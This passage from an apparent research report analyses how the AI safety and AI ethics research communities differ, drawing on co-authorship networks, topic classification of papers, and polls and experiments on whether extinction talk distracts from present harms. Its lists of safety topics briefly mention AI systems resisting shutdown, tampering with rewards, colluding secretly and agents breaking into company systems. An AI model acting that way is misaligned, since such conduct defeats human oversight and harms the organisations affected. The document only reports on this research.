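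This problem does not invalidate the baseline. In the example of 100 links, safety authors hold 111 of the 200 link ends and ethics authors hold 89, so joining the ends at random would give a homophily of about 51 per cent. There are about a third as many links between the two groups as chance would produce.

But some of the gap between 51 and 83 per cent comes from the method, because the labels and the links come from the same papers. In a simple model, researchers choose their co-authors at random and toss a coin to decide whether each paper will be about safety or ethics. Everyone writes three papers, each with a different team, and gets the label that fits most of them. Two people who have written a safety paper together each have a three in four chance of being labelled safety authors, because each needs only one more safety paper out of their other two. They get the same label 62.5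 per cent of the time, although nobody in the model prefers one group to the other.

Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it separates authors' labels from the papers they wrote. Big teams make the effect stronger, because a paper with three authors creates three links while one with 20 creates 190, all between people who share that paper's keywords. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together.

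Roytburg and Miller's own table of authors provides the strongest evidence against two entirely separate camps. Among people with at least two papers in the collection, 51 per cent have written about both safety and ethics, compared with about 9 per cent of people with only one paper. Only 9.5 per cent of papers cover both subjects, so many people in the first group have probably written one paper purely about safety and another purely about ethics. If a researcher wrote two papers and drew the subject of each at random from the whole collection, the chance of covering both subjects would be 59 per cent. The actual figure is lower, even though it includes people with many more than two papers, who have more opportunities to cover both. This suggests that researchers do specialise, although about half of those with at least two papers have worked on both subjects.

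An author can be labelled mixed without much commitment to the other side's concerns, because the labels are based on vocabulary. "Transparency" is an ethics keyword, so a safety researcher who uses the word in an abstract about the inner workings of a language model may count as a mixed author without having thought about discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two fields share some topics, including transparency.

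### Paths through a few authors

Two researchers who have never worked together may still be linked by a chain of one or more co-authors, and the chain with the fewest steps is called the *shortest path* between them. Roytburg and Miller found that the 1 per cent of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. The top 5 per cent lie on 88.1 per cent of them. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 per cent of *papers*, but the results are for authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is extremely fragile because it depends on so few people.

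Their null models suggest that most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. When the labels are shuffled at random, the top 1 per cent still lie on 52.9 per cent of the paths between the two groups. That is five percentage points lower than with the real labels, a statistically significant but small difference. Any division of this network into two groups would make them look dependent on the same few well-connected people. When the links are redrawn at random, keeping only each person's number of co-authors, the figure falls to 38.3 per cent, about two thirds of its real value.

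Roytburg and Miller also tested the effect of removing the best-connected authors. After they removed 100 people, the share of paths that ran through the top 1 per cent fell to zero, which they present as a collapse. It fell to zero in both null models too, probably because the 100 people included everyone in the top 1 per cent. Paths between the two groups remained, and 81.8 per cent of them ran through the top 5 per cent. In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc misread the result as meaning that without these authors the two communities are "completely disconnected".

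A change in homophily is better evidence that well-connected people link the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors, about 9 per cent of the network, homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent. These authors had a disproportionate share of the links between the fields. This is not very surprising, since people who publish a lot have more chances to work on a second subject, but it means that the less prolific majority cross over less often than the average suggests.

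The last test measures how many pairs of authors can reach each other within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each group are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the group labels are shuffled. Roytburg and Miller say this confirms the schism. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors are connected within five steps. At seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group is one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

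The expected figure of 21.5 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If only the pure authors' labels had been shuffled, it would be the average for the three kinds of pair, a little under 19 per cent. Roytburg and Miller probably shuffled the labels of mixed authors as well. Mixed authors tend to have more papers and so more connections, so including them would raise the expected figure and make the crossing pairs look more isolated than they are.

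By these numbers, safety authors form a fairly tight network with smaller groups of ethics authors scattered around it, rather than the two opposing blocs usually described. This pattern may partly reflect the choice of conferences, since the data leave out papers that ethics researchers write together for law or sociology journals.

### Discipline and employer

People mostly write papers with colleagues who have similar training and work in the same building. If safety researchers tend to be machine learning engineers and ethics researchers tend to be social scientists, the two groups would seldom write papers together even if they admired each other's work.

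Research on gender shows how much the pool of available co-authors can affect who writes with whom. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape*, studied about 250,000 papers from JSTOR, a large archive of academic journals. They measured homophily, the tendency to write with people of the same gender, as the probability that a man's co-author is a man minus the probability that a woman's co-author is a man. The result is 1 if men and women never write together and close to 0 if gender makes no difference. For the whole archive it was 0.11. But some specialisms have many more women than others, and people write within their specialism. To account for this, they built a null model that moved authors around at random while mostly keeping them in their own specialism and period. It gave 0.06, which means that more than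 half of the apparent preference came from who was available to work with.

Wang and colleagues also give an example in which the effect is larger. In two small specialisms with very different shares of men and women, the measure is slightly below zero, so neither shows any preference for co-authors of the same gender. Pooling the two raised the measure to 0.45, although nobody had changed co-authors.

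Roytburg and Miller's null models have no equivalent safeguard. They treat the whole network as a single pool, in which a linguist in Edinburgh is as likely to write with a robotics engineer in Beijing as with another linguist in Edinburgh. A better model would shuffle labels only among people who share a discipline or publish at the same conference. It should not restrict the shuffling to people with the same exact topic, though. Gender is separate from a researcher's specialism, but safety is itself a specialism, so such a model would assume the divide it was meant to test.

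It would also help to know how often people cross between other neighbouring specialisms, such as computer vision and speech recognition. If homophily there is also around 80 per cent, the figure for safety and ethics is ordinary. In a blog post, Bradleclerc compares the safety and ethics figure with a study of Brazilian science, in which 35 per cent of collaborations crossed disciplinary lines, but warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. One reason is that the share of random pairs that fall within a group depends on how many groups there are. If the groups are of equal size, the share is half with two groups and a tenth with ten.

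*What holds AI safety together*, by social science PhD students, maps the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Even within this field, university and company researchers formed distinct clusters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than the leading universities, which the students take as a sign that the companies are more insular. People who had listed more than one affiliation made up less than 10 per cent of the 1,815 authors but more than 60 per cent of the quarter who most often connected others. So AI safety also relies on a small group to connect its researchers, though it is not usually described as a field divided into hostile camps.

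The students chose their 200 papers by hand, from reading lists and what safety researchers treat as the canon. They published the maps to ask for corrections, and several readers told them the sample was too small. One pointed out that many papers come from fellowship programmes that borrow mentors from other institutions, which could make universities look more central than they are. The pattern of go-betweens may change with a larger sample, but it resembles the one Roytburg and Miller found in a network more than twice the size.

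Roytburg and Miller argue that the barriers between safety and ethics are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual", because the two fields stay separate even though their topics overlap. Their data cannot establish this, because a co-authorship network would look much the same whether people avoided each other out of dislike, worked for different employers or studied different questions. Roytburg and Miller suggest that disputes such as the distraction argument underlie the separation, but they did not test this.

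### Forums, careers and grants

To learn why people end up on one side, researchers have to look at what happens before anyone writes a paper. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, did this for AI safety in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They argue that several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk, have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with clear shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

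They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about how AI will shape the future, decides to work on the risks and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers posted by other forum members. By the time the student publishes anything, the community has influenced their choice of career, employer and reading, and most of their likely co-authors are people they met along the way.

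Grants strengthened the same network. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, paid for organisations, research, media and individual projects. Ahmed and colleagues say this funding expanded the effective altruist and longtermist communities and their influence on outsiders. The fund dissolved after FTX collapsed, but the community continued. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so they still take part in debates about AI in many settings. A count of conference papers misses most of this activity.

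Ahmed and colleagues describe a single coherent community, while the PhD students think AI safety looks more like a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but keep their independence. Both can be right, because people may share values and read the same forums while their employers limit whom they can write with. The two projects also studied a narrower group than Roytburg and Miller did. Many of the engineers counted as safety authors by keyword have probably never posted on an effective altruist forum, and the people who do post there may be further from AI ethics than the conference figures suggest.

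The Princeton study covers only the AI safety community. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge AI ethics as a parallel community but deliberately leave it out, so their study can't measure the distance between the two. A student who cares about surveillance may well follow a similar route, from a campus group through a fellowship to a first paper at FAccT. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that there is no equivalent study of AI ethics, so nobody knows how closed that route is.

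## What each community's research is about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of the two fields directly, since co-authorship records cannot show how far they differ. The comparison covers all 1,775 papers that AIES and FAccT published from 2018 to July 2025 and 1,780 safety papers that the pair collected, also up to July 2025. They conclude that researchers in the two fields worry about different harms but work on many of the same problems, and that these shared problems are a promising place to start cooperating.

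### Sorting 3,555 papers by subject

In one comparison, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh calculated a *log-odds ratio* for each word, which measures how much more common the word is in ethics abstracts than in safety abstracts. If "fairness" made up 20 of every 10,000 words in ethics abstracts and 1 of every 10,000 in safety abstracts, the ratio would be about 20, and its natural logarithm, the word's score, would be about 3. A word equally common in both collections scores zero, and a word more common in safety abstracts has a negative score. Words for injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition appear almost only in the ethics collection, while words for catastrophic risk, technical bugs and backdoor attacks appear almost only in the safety collection.

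Researchers can discuss the same subject in different words, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also classified the papers by hand. They listed 60 risks and 79 remedies for ethics, and 56 risks and 70 remedies for safety. One of them read every paper's title and abstract and labeled the paper twice, once from its own field's lists and once from all the lists together, using up to three labels each time. An ethics paper with a safety label, or a safety paper with an ethics label, pointed to a shared topic.

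This design assumes from the start that there are two fields, and it classifies papers as ethics solely by the conference where they appeared. A 2018 AIES paper on making learning agents less greedy therefore counts as ethics, although it deals with the kind of side effect that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described two years earlier. On the safety side, the paper given as an example for malicious deepfakes is by OpenAI researchers and presents a faster way to generate images. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which aims to bring social science into safety research, because it was unclear what the term covered. Excluding it probably makes the fields look further apart than they are.

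Nobody independently repeated the labelling, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have chosen the same labels. An abstract may also leave out a concern that takes up several pages of the paper.

### Subjects that belong mostly to one side

Several subjects appear almost only in ethics papers: *recourse* (a person's ability to get an automated decision about them changed), the unequal effects of environmental damage, algorithmic management of workers, and data collection without consent. Ethics researchers also use participatory methods, in which the people a system will affect help design or assess it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found these methods almost entirely absent from safety research.

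Safety papers account for most of the work on agents tampering with the reward signal they learn from, AI systems that improve themselves, and secret cooperation between agents. Safety researchers also study whether the reasoning a language model writes before answering really explains its answer. If it does, people can monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this method only in safety research.

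Only three papers received the label for reward tampering and 12 the label for climate inequity, compared with 37 for self-improvement, 97 for recourse and 290 for participatory design. Three papers are too few to tell us much about a field, even if they all come from it.

Bias in automated decisions is by far the most common label at the two ethics conferences, with 843 papers, and another 319 papers are about how to measure fairness. Some of the main concerns of tech justice campaigners are much rarer. Only 16 papers are labelled as covering abuse of the low-paid workers who prepare training data, 22 as covering the use of algorithms to manage and watch employees, and 14 as covering AI's energy use. Corporate capture of regulation is more common, with 75. The conferences are therefore a poor guide to what the tech justice movement cares about, even though many of its best-known members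 have published there.

The most common safety label, poor choices in building a model, applies to 282 papers. Resistance to being shut down has 34 papers, and the design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons has 21. Another 120 papers deal with instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. These goals are central to many arguments about loss of control. Research on the feared catastrophes is therefore substantial, but it is a minority of the field.

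### How much safety research is about catastrophe

An earlier review by the same two researchers, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), reached a similar result. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from 11 influential works, then removed any that had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. This reduced 2,783 candidates to 383.

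They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or damaged images that make a classifier fail. The second largest dealt with lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its decisions. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, included mathematical work on agents that change their own code or seize control of their rewards, along with the few papers directly about existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article about the review, Kasirzadeh (2025) reports that about two thirds of the papers proposed or tested a specific remedy.

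The review shows that much research published as safety research concerns ordinary failures of present systems. It is weaker evidence about the AI safety community described in this report's opening pages, because its search terms influenced the result. Engineers have long used "robust" for methods that cope with bad data, so a search for the word will find many papers about bad data. The databases also miss most of the preprints and forum posts in which people write about extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that there is no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety, so different search terms could have given a different picture of the field.

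Readers can't tell an author's motive from a paper's topic. A researcher who fears human extinction from AI may spend a career studying how systems handle noisy data, believing that a system that fails on a blurred photograph will also fail when the stakes are higher. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* encouraged this kind of work.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that today's fixes will not work on a superintelligent system, and replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps. Early aircraft inspections became strict airworthiness rules after decades of learning from failures. The comparison supports work on present systems, but it is less reassuring about a failure that nobody survives, because nobody would be left to learn from it as engineers learned from plane crashes.

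Of the 1,780 safety papers in the 2026 study, 383 came from the 2025 review. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate collections of papers.

### Shared problems and different purposes

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety papers often take up the same problem for different reasons:

| Shared problem | What ethics papers mostly ask | What safety papers mostly ask |
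|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems | Do they measure fairness properly? | Do they reveal weak performance, misuse or uncontrollable abilities? |
| Gaps in governance | Who is liable when a system does harm? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Lack of data transparency | Where did the data come from, and is any of it stolen or abusive? | How does the data affect what a model memorises and can do? |
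| Distribution shift, when new data differ from the training data | Is the system still fair? | Does it still work? |
| Misuse | Can people use it for impersonation or unethical commands? | Can attackers get past its safeguards or poison its training data? |

Interpretability, the attempt to understand why an AI system produces a particular output, can serve both purposes. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, a *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision. For a model *f* and an application *x*, this means finding the application *x′* closest to *x* for which *f(x′)* differs from *f(x)*.

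An ethics researcher wants to know whether someone refused a loan can act on the explanation they are given. "You would have got the loan with £1,500 less debt" tells them what to change. An explanation that depends on their age does not, and may be evidence of discrimination. A safety researcher can run nearly the same calculation to look for weaknesses. If adding a meaningless phrase to the application reverses the decision, the model is fragile and an attacker could exploit it. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold a system to account after it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

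Safety researchers have gone further in tracing how the internal parts of large models produce their behaviour, a field called *mechanistic interpretability*. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks the first one's activity down into a few features at a time, in the hope that each will match an idea people can recognise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list most such work as exclusive to safety, but interpretability in general as shared. Both classifications are reasonable, because whether a topic counts as shared depends on how narrowly it is defined. Ethics researchers have also begun to use related tools to find bias inside models, so the difference in purpose is a tendency with many exceptions.

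Both communities have methods for learning what people value. Ethics researchers have developed ways to collect the values of different groups and build them into AI systems. Safety researchers infer values from people's behaviour, or train models on human ratings of the models' answers. A company that trains a chatbot on such ratings has to decide whose ratings to use, which is a question for both fields.

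### Whether the texts are growing more alike

To see whether the fields are converging, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program that turns each abstract into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculated the *cosine similarity* of each pair of lists, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between ethics and safety papers rose over the years. They also compared each year's papers with the other field's overall average and found that safety papers had moved towards ethics more than ethics papers had towards safety.

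They warn that AI may account for part of the rise, because researchers increasingly use it to help write papers and it makes their prose more uniform. AI writing tools could not explain any increase before late 2022, when they became common. They also treat the result as exploratory and put it in the supplement.

Changes in what the collections contain could have a similar effect. FAccT began small, so the ethics average mostly reflects recent work, much of it written after language models became a major subject. The safety collection goes back further and includes older work on robots. A safety paper from 2024 could resemble the ethics average simply because it is about language models, even if safety researchers have become no more interested in discrimination.

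Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" has also widened. The usual engineering definition is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment, but they say people who work on AI now also apply the word to systemic injustice, existential risk and milder harms to mental wellbeing. They take no position on whether this is progress. If they are right, some work that would once have been called ethics is now called safety, and the two literatures would seem to converge without anyone changing what they study.

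### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four ways in which researchers can respond to the tension between the fields:

- *Radical confrontation* means trying to discredit the other side. It can expose whose evidence people treat as authoritative, but it often turns into personal attacks.
- *Disengagement* means refusing to discuss the dispute. This keeps attention on technical work and leaves misunderstandings in place.
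- *Compartmentalised coexistence* means sharing conferences or committees while each side keeps to its own agenda. It helps to build coalitions, but problems that belong to both sides can go unnoticed.
- *Critical bridging* means stating the disagreements openly and working together where possible, for instance by designing a test of a system jointly.

They favour bridging, though they accept that it isn't always possible and that compromise can weaken either side's demands. To see how common each response is, they gave the full text of 3,536 papers to a language model, GPT-6 Luna. It gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly the paper engaged with the other field's positions and one for how far the paper combined the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

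| Response | Engagement | Integration | All papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The scoring puts 95 per cent of papers in the disengaged group, but it doesn't measure refusal to engage, so the figure isn't evidence of mutual hostility. A paper on fairer credit scores counts as disengaged if it never mentions AI safety. The coexistence label is also misleading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe coexistence as an appearance of unity without real integration, but a paper needs a high integration score to be in that group, which means it argues that the two fields' concerns are connected. On that reading, 131 papers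 connect the concerns and 32 attack the other field.

About 26 of the 32 confrontational papers come from the ethics conferences. One of them argues that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that systems in use often lack. The count agrees with Häggström's impression that most of the attacks come from the ethics side, but it also shows how few ethics researchers take part. The safety collection leaves out forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers may be ruder than in papers.

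Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores for every paper it had first placed in one of the three rare groups, and for 100 of those it had classed as disengaged. Their initial agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures do not come from independent judgements. A sample of 100 can also miss a small error rate. If the model had misclassified 2 per cent of the unchecked papers, about 65 more would belong in the rare groups, which have only 163 papers between them.

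The papers that do engage with the other field often deal with human values and what an AI system should aim for. Moral reasoning is a topic in about 30 per cent of both bridging and confrontational papers, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged ones. Bridging papers may use a safety method to decide whose values a system should follow, while confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. No paper in either group is about making systems robust against attack, compared with a fifth of disengaged papers.

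### Shared topics, separate authors

These findings are compatible with Roytburg and Miller's result that more than 80 per cent of co-author links stay within one field. Two researchers can both describe their work as interpretability and still have little practical reason to write together. Someone studying loan refusals may need a lawyer and a group of rejected applicants, while someone tracing a model's internal features needs engineers and a lot of computing power.

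The fields may also agree more on using the word "safety" than on what it means. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* calls safety a *boundary object*, something different groups can use together while understanding it differently. Its example is a White House executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, in which safety seems to cover civil rights and lost jobs as well as biosecurity.

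Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and the rest usually mention it only in passing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one field can therefore reinvent what the other already has. Machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, is a likely candidate. They list it in one place as exclusive to safety and in another as shared, because some ethics researchers study it as a way to protect privacy. Removing a patient's records from a medical model and removing instructions for making a pathogen from a chatbot require similar mathematics, but people would probably go to different researchers for each.

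## Whether talk of extinction draws attention and money from present harms

The two fields mostly ignore each other in their papers, but they may still compete for the same readers, legislators and funders. People who make the distraction argument believe they do, and that present harms get less attention and money as a result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, separates the steps in this argument. For example, someone who points to the rise in AI investment in 2023 still has to show that talk of extinction caused it, and that it took something away from work on present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it made people both more eager to invest in AI and more worried about where it was heading.

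The argument leads to a different prediction for each resource that talk of extinction might use up:

- *Public concern.* People who read about extinction should become less worried about discrimination or job losses than similar people who don't.
- *Press and political attention.* Present harms should get fewer news stories, bills and hearings than they would have had without the warnings.
- *Research money.* Funders should give less to work on present harms because they are giving to AI safety.
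- *The remits of public bodies.* Agencies should drop present harms from their duties to make room for catastrophes.

Researchers can test the first prediction by experiment. To test the others, they have to compare what happened with a guess about what would have happened if nobody had warned of extinction.

### The survey experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the United Kingdom. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

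Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the three groups.

Participants in Study 1 then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood within the next ten years and about impact, and in Study 3 they used all three questions. These are the effects of reading about extinction:

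| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
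| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some significant results by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

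People who read headlines about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also rose, though only the one from Study 1 was significant after the adjustment. If worry were a fixed quantity, ratings for immediate harms should have fallen. In Study 3, participants in general also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

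The one fall came in Study 2, where reading about extinction lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the true effect is probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large loss of concern is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The designs also differed, since participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, while those in Study 3 rated them all.

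The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as mixed for immediate harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what happens to someone who reads such headlines every week for three years. They also took part at least eight months after the open letters of 2023, by which time many must already have heard that AI might kill everyone. If the earlier news had made people care less about discrimination, it would have done so in the control group too, and comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

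A participant in the experiments can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it affects agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

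No other team appears to have repeated the experiments. The nearest equivalent is a survey of only 82 people, some of whom answered questions about AI safety before those about AI bias. Those who did were no less concerned about bias than the rest, and more supportive of policies against it. People who worried more about one subject also tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

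### Which risks the public ranks highest

Talk of extinction does not seem to have crowded out people's other worries. In the largest recent survey, YouGov showed 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. Job loss worried 64 per cent of them, losing the ability to think for themselves 56 per cent, and misinformation 52 per cent. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

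A smaller poll by YouGov (2026), of 1,099 American adults in the spring of 2026, had a similar result. These are some of the shares who were "very concerned":

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% |
| Erosion of privacy | 54% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 52% |
| Concentration of power in technology companies | 46% |
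| Replacement of jobs | 45% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% |
| The end of the human race (a separate question) | 18% |

Bias drew the least concern of the 15 harms in the main question, although it is by far the most common subject at the ethics conferences. Researchers who work on it might reasonably feel that the public overlooks them. But most of the harms that worry people more are also present harms, and tech justice groups campaign on several of them, including surveillance and corporate power. Twice as many people were very concerned about bias as about extinction.

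Fear of extinction looked much more common by the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, compared with 45 per cent in YouGov's spring poll. Some of the difference comes from the wording, because Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked about the possibility that it "will cause the end of the human race". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month as the Quinnipiac poll, found that most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent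 about autonomous agents.

In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Many supporters of tech justice are liberals, so a poll that tracked the same people's concern about discrimination over those years would be a good test of whether concern about extinction draws attention from present harms.

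People can also believe that AI may kill everyone without acting on that belief. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since fear of extinction so rarely changes voters' priorities, it is unlikely to have made them less concerned about discrimination.

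Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups that want the public involved in governing AI, found that messages about extinction had not produced sustained action. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If safety campaigners act on these findings, they will spend more time talking about present harms.

Experts worry about both communities' subjects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that concerned them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent.

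### Attention after the letters of 2023

The spring of 2023 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on press and political attention. The pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared about ten weeks apart, and extinction was suddenly in the news. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent by early August 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. General concern about AI rose sharply over the period of the letters, but the question doesn't distinguish between kinds of harm.

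One analysis compared Google searches for 14 topics in the months between ChatGPT's release and the burst of extinction stories with searches in the months after that burst. The topics were five AI ethics advocates, five organisations and four subjects such as algorithmic bias and copyright. Searches rose for 11 topics and fell for autonomous weapons, the Alan Turing Institute and, very slightly, Emily Bender. Advocates of AI ethics also gained Twitter followers faster than before, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump around the time of the letters.

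Interest in everything to do with AI was growing, so the letters could have drawn attention away from algorithmic bias even if searches for it rose. For example, searches might have doubled that year without the letters but risen by only half with them.

One way to deal with this is to estimate how searches for each topic move with searches for existential risk after accounting for general interest in AI. The results are mixed. When searches for existential risk were one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies) higher, searches for Bender were about 0.4 standard deviations higher and those for the Algorithmic Justice League 0.3 higher. Searches for copyright were 0.3 lower and those for "AI ethics" 0.1 lower. The other ten effects were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero.

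Two of the four results are negative, as the distraction argument predicts, and the other two are positive. All four depend on the assumption that only general interest in AI affected both sets of searches. That is doubtful for copyright, since authors and artists were suing AI companies that year on their own timetable. Searches are also a poor substitute for press coverage, because they record what readers look for rather than what editors print. This evidence is weak and can at most make a large, general loss of attention seem unlikely.

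Governments also continued to address present harms. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League had warned that month that playing down existing harms diverts money and legislators' attention from them, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. In the European Union, a group of legislators who doubted the pause letter's claims about existential risk wrote their own letter, which may have sped up the AI Act.

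The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four discussions about risk were on subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The agenda had a fixed number of places, so each discussion of catastrophe took one that could have gone to something else. The organisers said they didn't mean to minimise bias or job losses, which they thought existing national and international processes could handle better. That is a reasonable division of work if those processes are active and have enough money, but otherwise present harms lose their place at the summit without being handled better elsewhere.

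### Whether the money comes from one pot

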